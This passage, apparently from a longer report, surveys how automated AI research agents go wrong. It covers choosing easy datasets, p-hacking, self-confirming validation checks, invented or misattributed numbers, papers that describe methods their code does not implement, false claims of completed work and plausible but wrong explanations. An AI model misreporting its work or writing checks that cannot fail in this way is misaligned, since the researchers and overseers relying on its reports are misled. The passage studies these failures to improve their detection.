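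Without those scores, The AI Scientist v2 had no information about difficulty, and 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest tier, close to the 20% expected by chance. With the scores, the share rose to 47.1%. These percentages cover only the research plans that named their datasets, which were 308 of 1,000 without the scores and 350 of 1,000 with them.

It is unclear whether the system was trying to make its own method look good. Its instructions were to justify the datasets by how they fit its "algorithm's strengths", which encourages a favourable choice. Easy datasets raise a method's accuracy, but previous scores on them are also high, which leaves less room to claim an improvement. The system also chose the datasets before running any experiments, so it selected them based on other people's results rather than its own.

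Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it chose any, and in 79.6% when the previous scores were missing. A random choice would produce those four about once in 4,845 runs. Because Luo and colleagues shuffled the list each time, choosing the first four did not favour easier or harder datasets. It could on a real list, where the order is seldom random.

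The metric test offered two measures of accuracy. The first, shape-weighted accuracy, is

Σ cᵢkᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i, from 1 to 4, and kᵢ is 1 if the model labels the row correctly and 0 otherwise. Colour-weighted accuracy counts colours instead. Luo and colleagues then flipped 30% of the test labels among rows with all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more, or among rows with all four colours, which does the opposite. A simple classifier scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by colour in the first case, and 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by colour in the second. Reporting only the better metric would therefore have gained 3.4 or 5.0 points.

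Neither system clearly took this opportunity. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was lower than the colour metric. According to its logs, it chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. When the colour metric came first, it reported both metrics in 17 runs and only the shape metric in three. The shape metric was the favourable one in those three, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

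The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting a measure of its own or a standard one such as the F1 score. In the other two runs it reported only the less favourable metric. Luo and colleagues conclude that the choices were arbitrary rather than deliberately misleading. With ten runs per condition, the test could have missed a weak preference for the better metric. Arbitrary choices don't raise scores on average, but they make it easier for someone to later pick the most flattering of several runs.

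### Significant findings in data with no effects

In the social sciences, the reported result is often a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is at most 0.05, so a valid test chosen in advance gives a false positive about 5% of the time.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. For comparison, 15 independent tests on such data will produce at least one significant result about 54% of the time, and about 41 tests will do so 88% of the time. The request for a compelling finding encouraged the agents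 to search for one, so these rates may not apply to an agent given a precisely specified question.

An agent doesn't have to look for small p-values deliberately. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that has two possible analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value. With no real effect, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the agent reports the first analysis half the time. Among those reports, the share with a p-value of at most u is

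(u − u²/2) / (1/2) = 2u − u²

For u = 0.05 this is 9.75%, so a mild preference for stronger results nearly doubles the false-positive rate, even though the agent calculates every p-value correctly.

Selection can also affect the verdict without changing the estimates much. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two coding agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis that predicted a negative effect. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both increases were within the noise. Yet the first agent's overall verdict flipped, and in one run it loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. In 5 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 under neutral instructions, the second agent adopted a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two estimates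 was significant.

Researchers who use language models to label texts for a statistical analysis have to choose a model and a prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that choosing these deliberately can make almost anything look statistically significant, even if the choice is limited to high-performing models.

### Checks that cannot fail

In one of the 800 agent runs in AutoResearchEval, the agent tried to explain why four related compounds decompose at different temperatures. It already knew the published temperatures, which range from about 330°C to 377°C. It built a model with six adjustable parameters and used an optimiser to fit them to those four temperatures. The fitted model matched each temperature to within about 0.1°C, and the agent reported this as the discovery of a mechanism.

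The match is genuine, but the optimiser was fitting the model to those four numbers, and with six parameters to adjust, a model based on the wrong mechanism could probably have matched them just as well. Fitting the model to three of the compounds and predicting the temperature of the fourth would be a test it could fail. An automated grader still gave the agent's conclusion 0.9 out of 1 for agreement with the published paper.

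Another agent had to learn the behaviour of a simulated system, Lorenz-96, from noisy observations. It wrote the system's standard equations into its program, with the usual value of 8 for the key constant, and ran them from the test's exact starting points. The test data came from the same equations, so the error was zero, compared with 0.21 for the best earlier method. The program also estimated the constant from the observations, getting 8.004, but it used exactly 8 unless the estimate was far off. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the agent's method could learn anything from the observations.

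Comparisons between methods can have the same flaw. One agent concluded that a simple decision-tree model predicted a building's cooling load 8.2 times as accurately as a neural network, but it had given only the tree model recent values of the load. The agent later found that the load one hour earlier was the strongest predictor. The tree model would probably have scored better even if the network were the better method.

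Attempts to reproduce published work carry a similar risk, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026). If a researcher asks an agent to try alternative defensible approaches and choose the one whose result is closest to the original, the agent can change the variables or the sample until it gets the published estimate. If it has enough options, it will reproduce the result whether or not the original analysis was sound.

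### Three common failures in AutoResearchEval

Fei and colleagues found circular validation in 69.0% of the 800 runs, substituted metrics in 68.1%, and overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78.1%. A single run can count towards all three. The first two rates ranged only from 64% to 74% across the eight combinations of model and tool, while overclaiming ranged from 69% to 88%. Fei and colleagues attribute the similar rates to the setup, in which no agent faced an outside check on its methods.

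The categories are broader than their names suggest. Circular validation includes reliance on unintended shortcuts, such as the constant in the Lorenz-96 run. A substituted metric is any measure that does not reflect the research objective. In one example, the source paper measured prediction error, but the agent reported the difference in digital tool adoption between small and larger firms. But agents on the open-ended tasks did not know what the paper had measured, so some of these substitutions may have been reasonable readings of a vague question.

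Overclaiming often involves accurate numbers. In one case, an agent compared two object detectors on a scale from 0 to 1, where a usable detector scores well above 0.5. One scored 0.015 and the other 0.150, and the agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement. The arithmetic is right, but neither detector works. The agent disclosed that the absolute scores were low but argued that the relative comparison was the reliable finding.

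All three rates depend on the automated judge that annotated the runs. It was told to find 25 to 40 distinct problems in most runs, and a checking program rejected reports with too few, which could have led it to report marginal ones. On the 50 runs that experts also labelled, 85.4% of the judge's findings matched the experts', and it found 80.7% of the problems they found. The unmatched findings and the missed problems roughly cancel in the totals. But the experts used the same rubric, and Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each kind of failure. The figures are good evidence that the problems are common, but the difference between 69.0% and 68.1% is too small to be meaningful.

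### Remedies and the freedom to explore

The simplest remedy for the problem in the swapping experiment is to choose using only validation data. The pipeline can hide test results from the reward function until the choice is final. This requires no judgement from the agent, but it does not stop the agent from choosing a favourable dataset or metric, or from running a check that cannot fail.

Preregistration goes further by requiring researchers to fix the hypothesis, data and analysis before seeing any results. Leech and colleagues consider it more practical for evaluating models than for designing them, because design is less predictable. An automated pipeline could enforce it by withholding the data until the agent has submitted a plan. Somebody outside the run would have to keep the plans, since an agent that can easily start a hundred runs could otherwise register a plan for each and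 show only the successful one.

A plan made in advance can still contain a useless test. In AutoResearchEval, an agent hypothesised that research combining three technologies was an emerging field rather than an established one. It would give up this hypothesis only if, among other conditions, more than half of the papers it collected covered all three technologies. Its search terms were so narrow that only about 0.67% did. Preregistering the plan would not have fixed this test, so someone also has to check whether the plan could produce an unfavourable result.

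Reporting all attempts lets readers see what the agent would otherwise have left out. It also helps later research, because agents that read only published successes get a distorted picture of what works. Chauhan, in *Dead Science Walking*, argues from rough estimates that a three-stage AI research pipeline could multiply this distortion by about 2.2. But Leech and colleagues point out that readers may not be able to make sense of everything a modern training process records. A list of attempts also doesn't automatically yield a valid p-value. Some agents in Gunsilius and colleagues' study adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem, because the results had also influenced which analyses they tried.

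The main objection to fixed plans is that exploratory research must be able to change course. A researcher who finds that a measure is broken should replace it, and unexpected results often raise better questions than the original one. Gunsilius and colleagues similarly argue that specifying the whole analysis in advance would remove the selection problem, but also much of what makes coding agents useful.

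It can be hard to tell a good reason for changing the plan from a convenient one. One AutoResearchEval agent simulated how people and AI could share the work of processing archives, and the results contradicted its hypothesis. The agent then decided that its measure was flawed because the measure automatically favoured the faster AI, and began a new simulation, which was too slow to finish. The criticism may well have been right, but the agent made it only after an unfavourable result. It could have reported the first result, explained the flaw and labelled the second simulation as exploratory.

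An agent can both explore and run a fair test if it uses different data for each. It can search freely in one part of the data, then settle on an analysis and run it once on a part it has never seen. Splitting the data makes each part smaller, so the agent may miss real effects. It also can't revise the analysis after the final test.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the agent free to explore all the data. After the agent reports a p-value u, they run its analysis code on many random subsamples of the data and sort them by whether the code gives a p-value of at most u. Then they restart the agent on subsamples of both kinds, with the original instructions, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. If that share is a₁ for the favourable subsamples and a₀ for the others, then

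corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 25% of the others. The corrected value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.2425) ≈ 0.069, which is no longer significant. If the two shares were equal, the p-value would stay at 0.03.

In simulations, this brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the results were favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis consistently. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it has not searched for a favourable result is therefore weak evidence.

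The correction requires many repeat runs and depends on the agent describing its analysis truthfully. It also works poorly for requests such as "find me something interesting", where the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice. It covers only the agent's choices, so it does not correct for a person who keeps rewording the instructions until a result appears.

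## Reports that do not match what was run

An agent that reports only its four best results did obtain those results, but agents also write papers about experiments that differ from the ones in their logs. Suppose an agent writes, "Our method reached 86% accuracy, averaged over ten seeds." A reader will assume that the code implements the method, that the agent trained ten models whose accuracy averaged 86%, and that the figure belongs to this method and not to a baseline. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and the reader can't tell from the sentence alone.

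### Four kinds of mismatch

The crudest mismatch is a reported number that no run produced. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that tried to pool the results of several weight-gain trials, but the tables in one source were images that its web tool could not read. The agent assumed a weight for the control group, derived the other averages from it, and then reported effect sizes, confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047. It labeled this step a reconstruction in its code comments, and some of the other inputs were genuine, but nobody had measured the numbers it filled in.

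Other numbers are real but misattributed. *Beyond fabrication* describes a paper that reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method (fidelity measures how close a quantum state is to the intended one). In the agent's files, 0.9992 is the baseline's fidelity.

In other cases the paper describes a method that the code does not implement. An agent in AutoResearchEval claimed to use published second-order calculations of the energy that a binary system loses as gravitational waves. Its code instead used a short polynomial with coefficients typed in by hand. The agent concluded that second-order effects are essential for a planned space-based detector, but the size of those effects came from the typed-in coefficients.

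Finally, an agent may report work that it never did. One agent studying two historical texts reported that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other. Its code contains no such catalogue, only 21 scores that the agent itself had assigned. An automated grader gave the run full marks.

These mismatches can overlap. An agent that presents one seed's result as an average over three has misattributed the number, and if it never trained the other two models, it has also claimed work it did not do. All of these mismatches differ from overclaiming, where the agent ran the experiment but drew too strong a conclusion. They also don't require intent to mislead, since an agent may write up its original plan after changing or shortening the experiment.

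### Integrity failures in Into the Unknown

Lee and colleagues told their nine agents in advance that every number in a paper had to trace back to a log, but 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity check. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers passed, the share of individual integrity items the agent passed, and how many papers had each of the three most common problems.

| Agent | Papers passed | Items passed | Paper and code differ | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
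|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 0 | 64.6% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
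| All | 21 | | 90 | 85 | 68 |

In 23 papers, the agent used held-out data during development. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed. Records were missing from 128 submissions, but this counted against completeness instead.

A paper could fail without being fraudulent, because strict grading allowed no failures among about 18 items per paper, and some of the failures were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Looser grading, which in effect allows about one failed item, raises the number of passing papers from 21 to 31. But all 31 come from the same three agents. The other six agents passed only about 54% to 67% of the items, so strict grading does not explain their failures.

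In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that the experiments were complete, but the program took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. It reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although the agent had never launched four of the planned ones. This is circular validation, because the check would have passed whatever the launch script left out. Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checks in 58 of them.

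Because GPT-6-Astra was also the grader, its first place needs some scrutiny. To check the grading, Lee and colleagues asked scientists to criticize three anonymous follow-ups to their own papers. The grader agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had met its research goal, and with 83% of their criticisms of major weaknesses that the rubric covered. But the scientists did not check integrity, and GPT-6-Astra had written none of the papers they read.

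In the second check, each model graded 52 papers four times. GPT-6-Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%. GPT-6-Astra was more consistent, but it could be consistently biased towards its own work.

*Beyond fabrication* tests this more usefully by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same rubric. Both graders failed OpenAI's two agents on the fewest integrity items and the open-weight models on the most. Because Claude Opus 5.5 comes from a rival company, this agreement makes it unlikely that GPT-6-Astra's lead is only self-preference. The pass rate is less robust, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30 papers and GPT-6-Astra passed six. Compared with GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample is too small to tell bias from chance.

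Run length does not explain the failures either. Papers that passed came from runs with a median length of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed, but this is because the better agents worked faster. Among runs by the same agent, longer ones were no worse.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* reports that about 80% of the cases inspected in an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025), had fabricated or invalidated results. That figure does not separate invented numbers from misattributed ones.

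To compare how often reported numbers are misattributed and how often they can't be found at all, *Beyond fabrication* had people search the agent's files for 256 numbers from 18 of the Into the Unknown submissions. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, not results. Of the other 211, people traced 158 to the right result, found 47 only as the result of something else, and could not find six. Misattributed numbers thus made up 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers. The sample included extra numbers that an automatic checker had already traced, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

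The six missing numbers are not proven inventions. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others without saving them.

However, some of the 47 may be invented. The study changed each number slightly, for example from 0.4583 to 0.4590, to get a value that should be wrong. About 88% of these altered values still appeared somewhere in the agent's files, because a large project contains thousands of numbers. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and could be counted as misattributed. One paper reported 1.57 as a multiplier for the number of quantum gates, but the 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

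The types of matches are better evidence for misattribution. Most were values closely related to the reported result, such as the baseline's score, a single seed's value instead of the average, or a standard deviation instead of a mean. Only a few were unrelated, such as the running time. Misattribution is therefore probably the main problem, but the 81% figure is less certain than it looks. The two people who labelled the numbers were on the research team, and they agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled after one of them had revised four labels to follow the written rules.

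The same abundance of numbers defeats the obvious automatic check, which is to search the files for each reported value. That check accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The study's own checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the label of each matching entry in the files:

score = words in common / √(words around the number × words in either place)

If ten words surround the number and the entry's label has four words, three of them shared, there are 11 different words in all. The score is then 3 / √(10 × 11) ≈ 0.29. The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the best scores of ten slightly altered values. It certified 0.8749 as a "half-chain entropy" because the files contain 0.87487 under almost the same name. It rejected 0.1000, supposedly an encoder's result, because the best of its 24 matches was a configuration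 setting.

People had traced 78 (92%) of the 85 numbers the checker certified. But the checker rejected about half of the traceable numbers in the sample, so a number it rejects is still more likely to be traceable than not. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the people, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. When the checker and the model both accepted a number, it was almost always traceable.

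On a larger set of 99 papers, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, although it had passed 90% of the integrity items. One possible reason is that GPT-6-Astra, as the grader, had only two or three items about numbers for each paper. It may have checked the headline results, which Claude Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly, and missed problems elsewhere. Nobody labelled enough of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers to test this explanation.

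*Beyond fabrication* recommends that agents insert numbers into the paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent copying errors, though an agent could still insert the wrong entry.

### Why re-running the code is not enough

A common way to check a result is to rerun the code and see whether it gives the same number. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared this with reading the code. They started with 188 code repositories and reports from AutoSOTA, a system of agents that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods. They could not audit 92, mostly because datasets or trained models were missing. For the other 96, they used three language models to look for contradictions between the report and the code, and three of the researchers verified the findings.

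The audit found contradictions in 28 of the 96 repositories. The most common problem was code that differed substantially from the described method (ten cases), followed by data leakage (seven), missing methods (four) and false settings (four). A repository could have more than one problem. Separately, agents tried to reproduce each reported result, and people checked the records.

| | Code agrees with report | Code contradicts report |
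|---|---|---|
| Result reproduced | 25 | 8 |
| Result not reproduced | 43 | 20 |

Eight of the 33 reproducible results (24%) came from code that contradicted the report, compared with 20 of the other 63 (32%). With so few repositories, chance could explain the difference. A successful re-run was therefore little evidence that the report described the code correctly.

Re-running the code tests whether it still produces the reported number, but not whether it implements the method in the report. According to the report in one repository, adding a new input, the estimated probability that a person receives the treatment, lowered the error in estimating treatment effects. But the evaluation code used a different technique. Someone who ran it could get the reported error and wrongly conclude that the new input works.

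A re-run also repeats any leakage, and a program that returns a stored answer will reproduce its result exactly. Misattributed numbers can go unnoticed too. The baseline will reach a fidelity of 0.9992 again, and a checker that looks only for that number will find it.

A failed re-run does not prove that a report is false. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but Shen and colleagues got only 30.66. They could not run the complete method because the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. They had found no contradiction between the report and the code.

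Their automatic auditor, ReAgent, reads the code and runs it. Its reported accuracy and recall imply that it flagged 23 of the 28 repositories with contradictions, but also 16 of the 68 without any. It caught seven of the eight whose results were reproducible. That is good enough to decide which repositories a person should read first, but too many of its warnings are false to treat them as final.

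Into the Unknown found that 90 of 135 papers did not match their code, a much higher rate than the 28 in 96 here. The difference is weak evidence of which agents are more reliable. AutoSOTA's agents had the narrower task of improving an existing method, and the audit left out almost half of the repositories. The two studies also used different standards for what counts as a contradiction.

### What improves with stronger models

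AutoResearchEval covers several kinds of mismatch across the same 100 tasks, so they can be compared. The table gives the number of runs in which the automated judge found each kind.

| Model | Invented results | Method not implemented as described | Claims traceable to no run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 63 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 74 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 | 70 | 51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 54 | 66 |
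| MiniMax-M3 | 19 | 75 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 | 72 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 82 | 68 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36 | 87 | 77 |
| Share of all 800 runs | 15.6% | 72.1% | 60.5% |

Invented results were 12 times as common with the worst model as with the best two. The other two problems varied much less between models and were common with all of them. In 63 of 100 runs, even Claude Opus 4.8 described a method that its code did not implement.

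Claims that no run supports are often less blatant than an invented table. One agent reported that removing half of a neural network's connections would cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file gives 1,191.4 picojoules both before and after the removal. The agent had halved the number while writing because it assumed the hardware would skip the missing connections.

GPT-5-mini does not fit a simple ranking by strength. Although it is a small model, it rarely invented results and reported the fewest methods that it had not implemented. But it gave up early in 44 runs, more than any other model, so it may have had less work to misdescribe. It also invented citations or experimental steps in 66 runs, compared with 14 for Claude Opus 4.8.

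Fei and colleagues do not expect stronger models to reduce unsupported claims much. The agent can already find the error, because it has both the report and the files that contradict it, but nothing in the setup forces it to compare them before it submits the report.

Into the Unknown suggests that newer models report what they ran more accurately. Claude Opus 4.8's papers differed from their code in all 15 cases, Claude Opus 5.5's in five, and GPT-6-Astra's in none. All three models had the same tasks and written rules, so the rules alone cannot explain the improvement. GPT-6-Astra's result comes from its own grading, but the improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5.5 does not depend on self-grading.

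## Why reviewers approve plausible but wrong explanations

A paper can match its code and logs exactly and still give the wrong reason for its result. Reviewers can easily miss the error because a wrong explanation may be as clear and sensible as the right one, and the paper often includes no alternative to compare it with.

### One jump in accuracy, four explanations

In the earlier symbol-task example, accuracy jumps from 79% to 97% after a small change to the learning rate, and the agent writes that the new rate lets the network capture whether a count is odd or even. Nobody has tested this causal story against the alternatives, and there are at least three. Test rows may have leaked into the training set. The scoring program may have a bug, such as skipping most of the wrong answers. Or the training may have started from a lucky random seed, in which case the old learning rate would sometimes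 do just as well. Luck in the test rows is not a serious alternative, because with 10,000 rows it moves the score by only about 0.4 points.

Any of the four explanations could account for a score of 97%. For each one, the table gives the accuracy to expect in two further tests if it alone explains the whole jump.

| Explanation | Same model, fresh rows, new scoring program | New random seeds, same pipeline |
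|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate | about 97% | about 97% |
| Leaked test rows | about 79% | about 97% |
| Bug in the scoring program | about 79% | about 97% |
| Lucky seed | about 97% | usually about 79% |

Retraining with new seeds can't expose a leak or a scoring bug, because either would inflate the new scores too. Testing the model on fresh rows would expose both, but not a lucky seed. If the seed was lucky, the model does label 97% of new rows correctly, and only the explanation for its score is wrong.

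If both tests give 97%, the learning rate probably caused the jump, but the claim about odd and even counts is still untested. The agent could test it by generating pairs of rows that differ only in whether a count is odd or even. If the claim is right, the old model should confuse the two rows in each pair and the new model should tell them apart.

### The missing step in the inference

A reviewer who accepts the agent's story is reasoning roughly as follows:

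1. The explanation is coherent. A learning rate can affect which patterns a network learns.
2. The explanation fits the result. A network that had learned to tell odd from even would score much higher, and this one did.
3. Therefore the explanation gives the true cause.

A coherent explanation that fits the result may still be wrong, because a leak is also a coherent explanation that fits. The fit is especially weak evidence if the agent wrote the explanation after seeing the score. If accuracy had fallen to 60%, the agent could have given another coherent explanation, that the new learning rate was too high for the network to settle. To decide between the agent's explanation and a leak, a reviewer needs the result of a test that would come out differently under each.

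A small calculation shows how much this step matters. Suppose that 30% of such jumps come from leaks and the other 70% from real effects. After the reviewer learns some new piece of evidence E, the chance of a leak is

P(leak | E) = 0.3 × P(E | leak) / [0.3 × P(E | leak) + 0.7 × P(E | real effect)]

Suppose the agent writes a fluent explanation 95% of the time, whether or not there is a leak. After the reviewer reads one, the chance of a leak is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.665), or 30%, the same as before. The reviewer may feel more confident but has no reason to be. If leaks were slightly harder to explain, so that the agent managed it only 90% of the time when there was one, the chance would fall only to 29%.

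Now suppose the reviewer asks for a test on fresh data, which 90% of real effects and 10% of leaks pass. Out of 100 such jumps, 63 of the 70 real effects and 3 of the 30 leaks would pass, so a pass lowers the chance of a leak to 3 in 66, or about 4.5%. The other 7 real effects and 27 leaks would fail, so a failure raises the chance of a leak to 27 in 34, or about 79%.

The starting figure matters too. If 60% of such jumps came from leaks, a pass would still leave a chance of about 14%.

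### Right results for the wrong reasons

Unsupported explanations were common in AutoResearchEval. Fei and colleagues report that 52.4% of the 800 runs presented a side effect of the pipeline as a finding, and 77.5% drew a conclusion that the method did not support. In 52.5%, the agent claimed to have tested a hypothesis that its experiment did not test. In 43.8%, the agent reached a correct result for the wrong reason. These categories overlap. The rates come from the same automated judge as before, so they are less certain than the general pattern.

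Fei and colleagues also point out that checking the files later cannot make up for an agent's failure to consider a second hypothesis. A reviewer can use the logs to find claims that they contradict, but the files contain no rival hypothesis to compare with the first, so the reviewer has to think of one unaided.

Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied wrong explanations in a physics problem with a known answer. A coding agent had to use a simulation of a light detector in ice to find out whether photon arrival times can distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line, and the light from one short stretch of its track reaches the detector almost all at once. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. The share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first is a good way to tell the two apart. At a distance of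 10 metres, it was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

Five agents got an open-ended version of the task. Three of them used a slightly different measure, the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time span. At 10 metres this also separated the particles well, with 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The electron figure was higher because electron events contain many more photons, so a few late ones stretch the time span and most of the rest fall into its first quarter. The agents instead attributed the gap to a sharper burst of early light from the electron's shower, but the muon produces the sharper burst. At 25 metres the share was 51% for both particles.

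The agents could easily have tested these two explanations against each other. If electrons produced the sharper burst, they would also have the larger share of photons in the first nanosecond. None of the three agents calculated that share, although they had the data. A reviewer who saw only the result at 10 metres would have found a real difference between the particles and a sensible physical reason for it.

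Another five agents received background notes that falsely claimed electrons would have the larger share of early light. All five tested the claim and rejected it. One then recommended using the spread of arrival times instead, partly because, it said, the muon's track creates a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own data at 10 metres showed a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds. The agent had checked the claim it was given but not the one it made itself. Seeing an agent correct other people's errors may therefore be weak evidence that it corrects its own.

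Eulig found results that looked right but had wrong explanations in 4 of 20 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs by two other models. In five of the 20, the instructions supplied the right measure, and none of those five had this problem. The problem was also absent from the runs of five agents told to challenge their own conclusions, but this is weak evidence that the instruction helps. Four of those agents chose the total number of photons or a statistical combination of measures, and a measure without a physical explanation could not count as having a wrong one. The instructions to all five also required them to test at 25 metres.

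Eulig proposes testing each claim under conditions similar to those in which the agent found it, such as at a greater distance. This would catch explanations that the agent has generalised too far. For the other cases, Eulig recalculates the result with the correct measure. Together the two checks caught all seven cases, but the second would often be unavailable in new research, where nobody knows the correct measure in advance.

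### Reviews that test only whether a story holds together

A reviewing step can make the same mistake as the agent it reviews. Eigen-Agent, a system for answering difficult science questions, has several language-model agents propose answers and a refinement step that improves each answer with ideas from the others. A reviewer, also a language model, then gives each solution marks from 0 to 5 for its logic, its answer and its explanation. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Eigen-Agent*, combine the marks as

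quality = 0.2 × logic + 0.6 × answer + 0.2 × explanation

and a solution passes if its quality is at least 3. The answer has the largest weight, but a solution with full marks for logic and explanation needs only about 1.7 out of 5 for its answer. The reviewer doesn't know the right answer either, so a persuasive argument may raise that mark as well.

One question concerned wheat proteins that help a plant detect microbes. Plants with both AKP1 and RIB3 reacted strongly to a microbial fragment, while plants with only one of the two did not react. This suggests that the two proteins work together as a receptor, which was the system's first answer and the correct one. The refinement step then changed it. A separate experiment had found no binding between AKP1 and RIB3, and the refinement step treated this as evidence against their working together. But that experiment had not included the microbial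 fragment, which the two proteins may need in order to bind. The refinement step also inferred from strong binding between two other proteins in the same experiment that one acts before the other, but the strength of binding doesn't reveal the order.

The reviewer kept the wrong answer. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the new answer being self-consistent, and they list the checks the reviewer skipped. The most telling check was whether the new answer could explain why plants needed both proteins to react. Only the original answer explains this, so the check could have decided between the two.

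Tang and colleagues wrote this list when they already knew the right answer, so the missing checks look more obvious than they would have been at the time. Adding the reviewing step also raised accuracy on 149 questions from 43.7% to 48.3%, or about seven more correct answers. A reviewer can improve a system's average accuracy and still approve individual errors that sound plausible.

Human reviewers may approve an unsupported explanation because their task is to judge something else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research to find out whether they understand it. A failed audit would stop any release that depends on the work. The proposal includes a fictional worked example, which Claude Fable generated and Bodkin and colleagues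 edited.

In the example, an engineer reran a set of benchmarks because one score swung by six points in the first run. The engineer lists three plausible causes: a bug in the data-loading order, competition for a shared computer cluster, and ordinary variation between runs. The second run used a new random seed on a reserved machine and gave a normal score, and the engineer reported only that run. When the auditor asks what justified leaving out the first run, the engineer can't say. The auditor still passes the work and recommends more rigorous error analysis.

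All three causes are compatible with a normal score in the second run. The engineer changed both the seed and the machine, so the rerun can't identify the cause. It also doesn't establish that the second score is the right one to report. Bodkin and colleagues agree that the analysis was flawed, but they pass the engineer because the audit is meant to detect people who don't understand their work, and this engineer understood the flaw when asked. They also argue that people have less reason to hide problems if honest errors of judgement don't fail an audit. That rule is reasonable for their purpose, but the pass is not evidence for the benchmark score.

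In a companion example, also invented, a team lead clearly explains a program that ranks trained models, then tells the auditor that it leaves out any training run that stopped early. The auditor asks to see where the code does this. The program actually keeps those runs and fills in their missing scores with the median score of the completed runs. The lead's general description had sounded fine, and the error came out only because the auditor asked a question whose answer could be checked.

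### Reviewers who already know the problem

In ordinary peer review, reviewers often don't ask such questions. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but does not ask them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Partly for these reasons, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a different kind of review, which they call a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors then grade the agent's attempt.

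They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for computing. It reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without human help on the research. The original authors gave the agent's first paper 2 out of 6 and its second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

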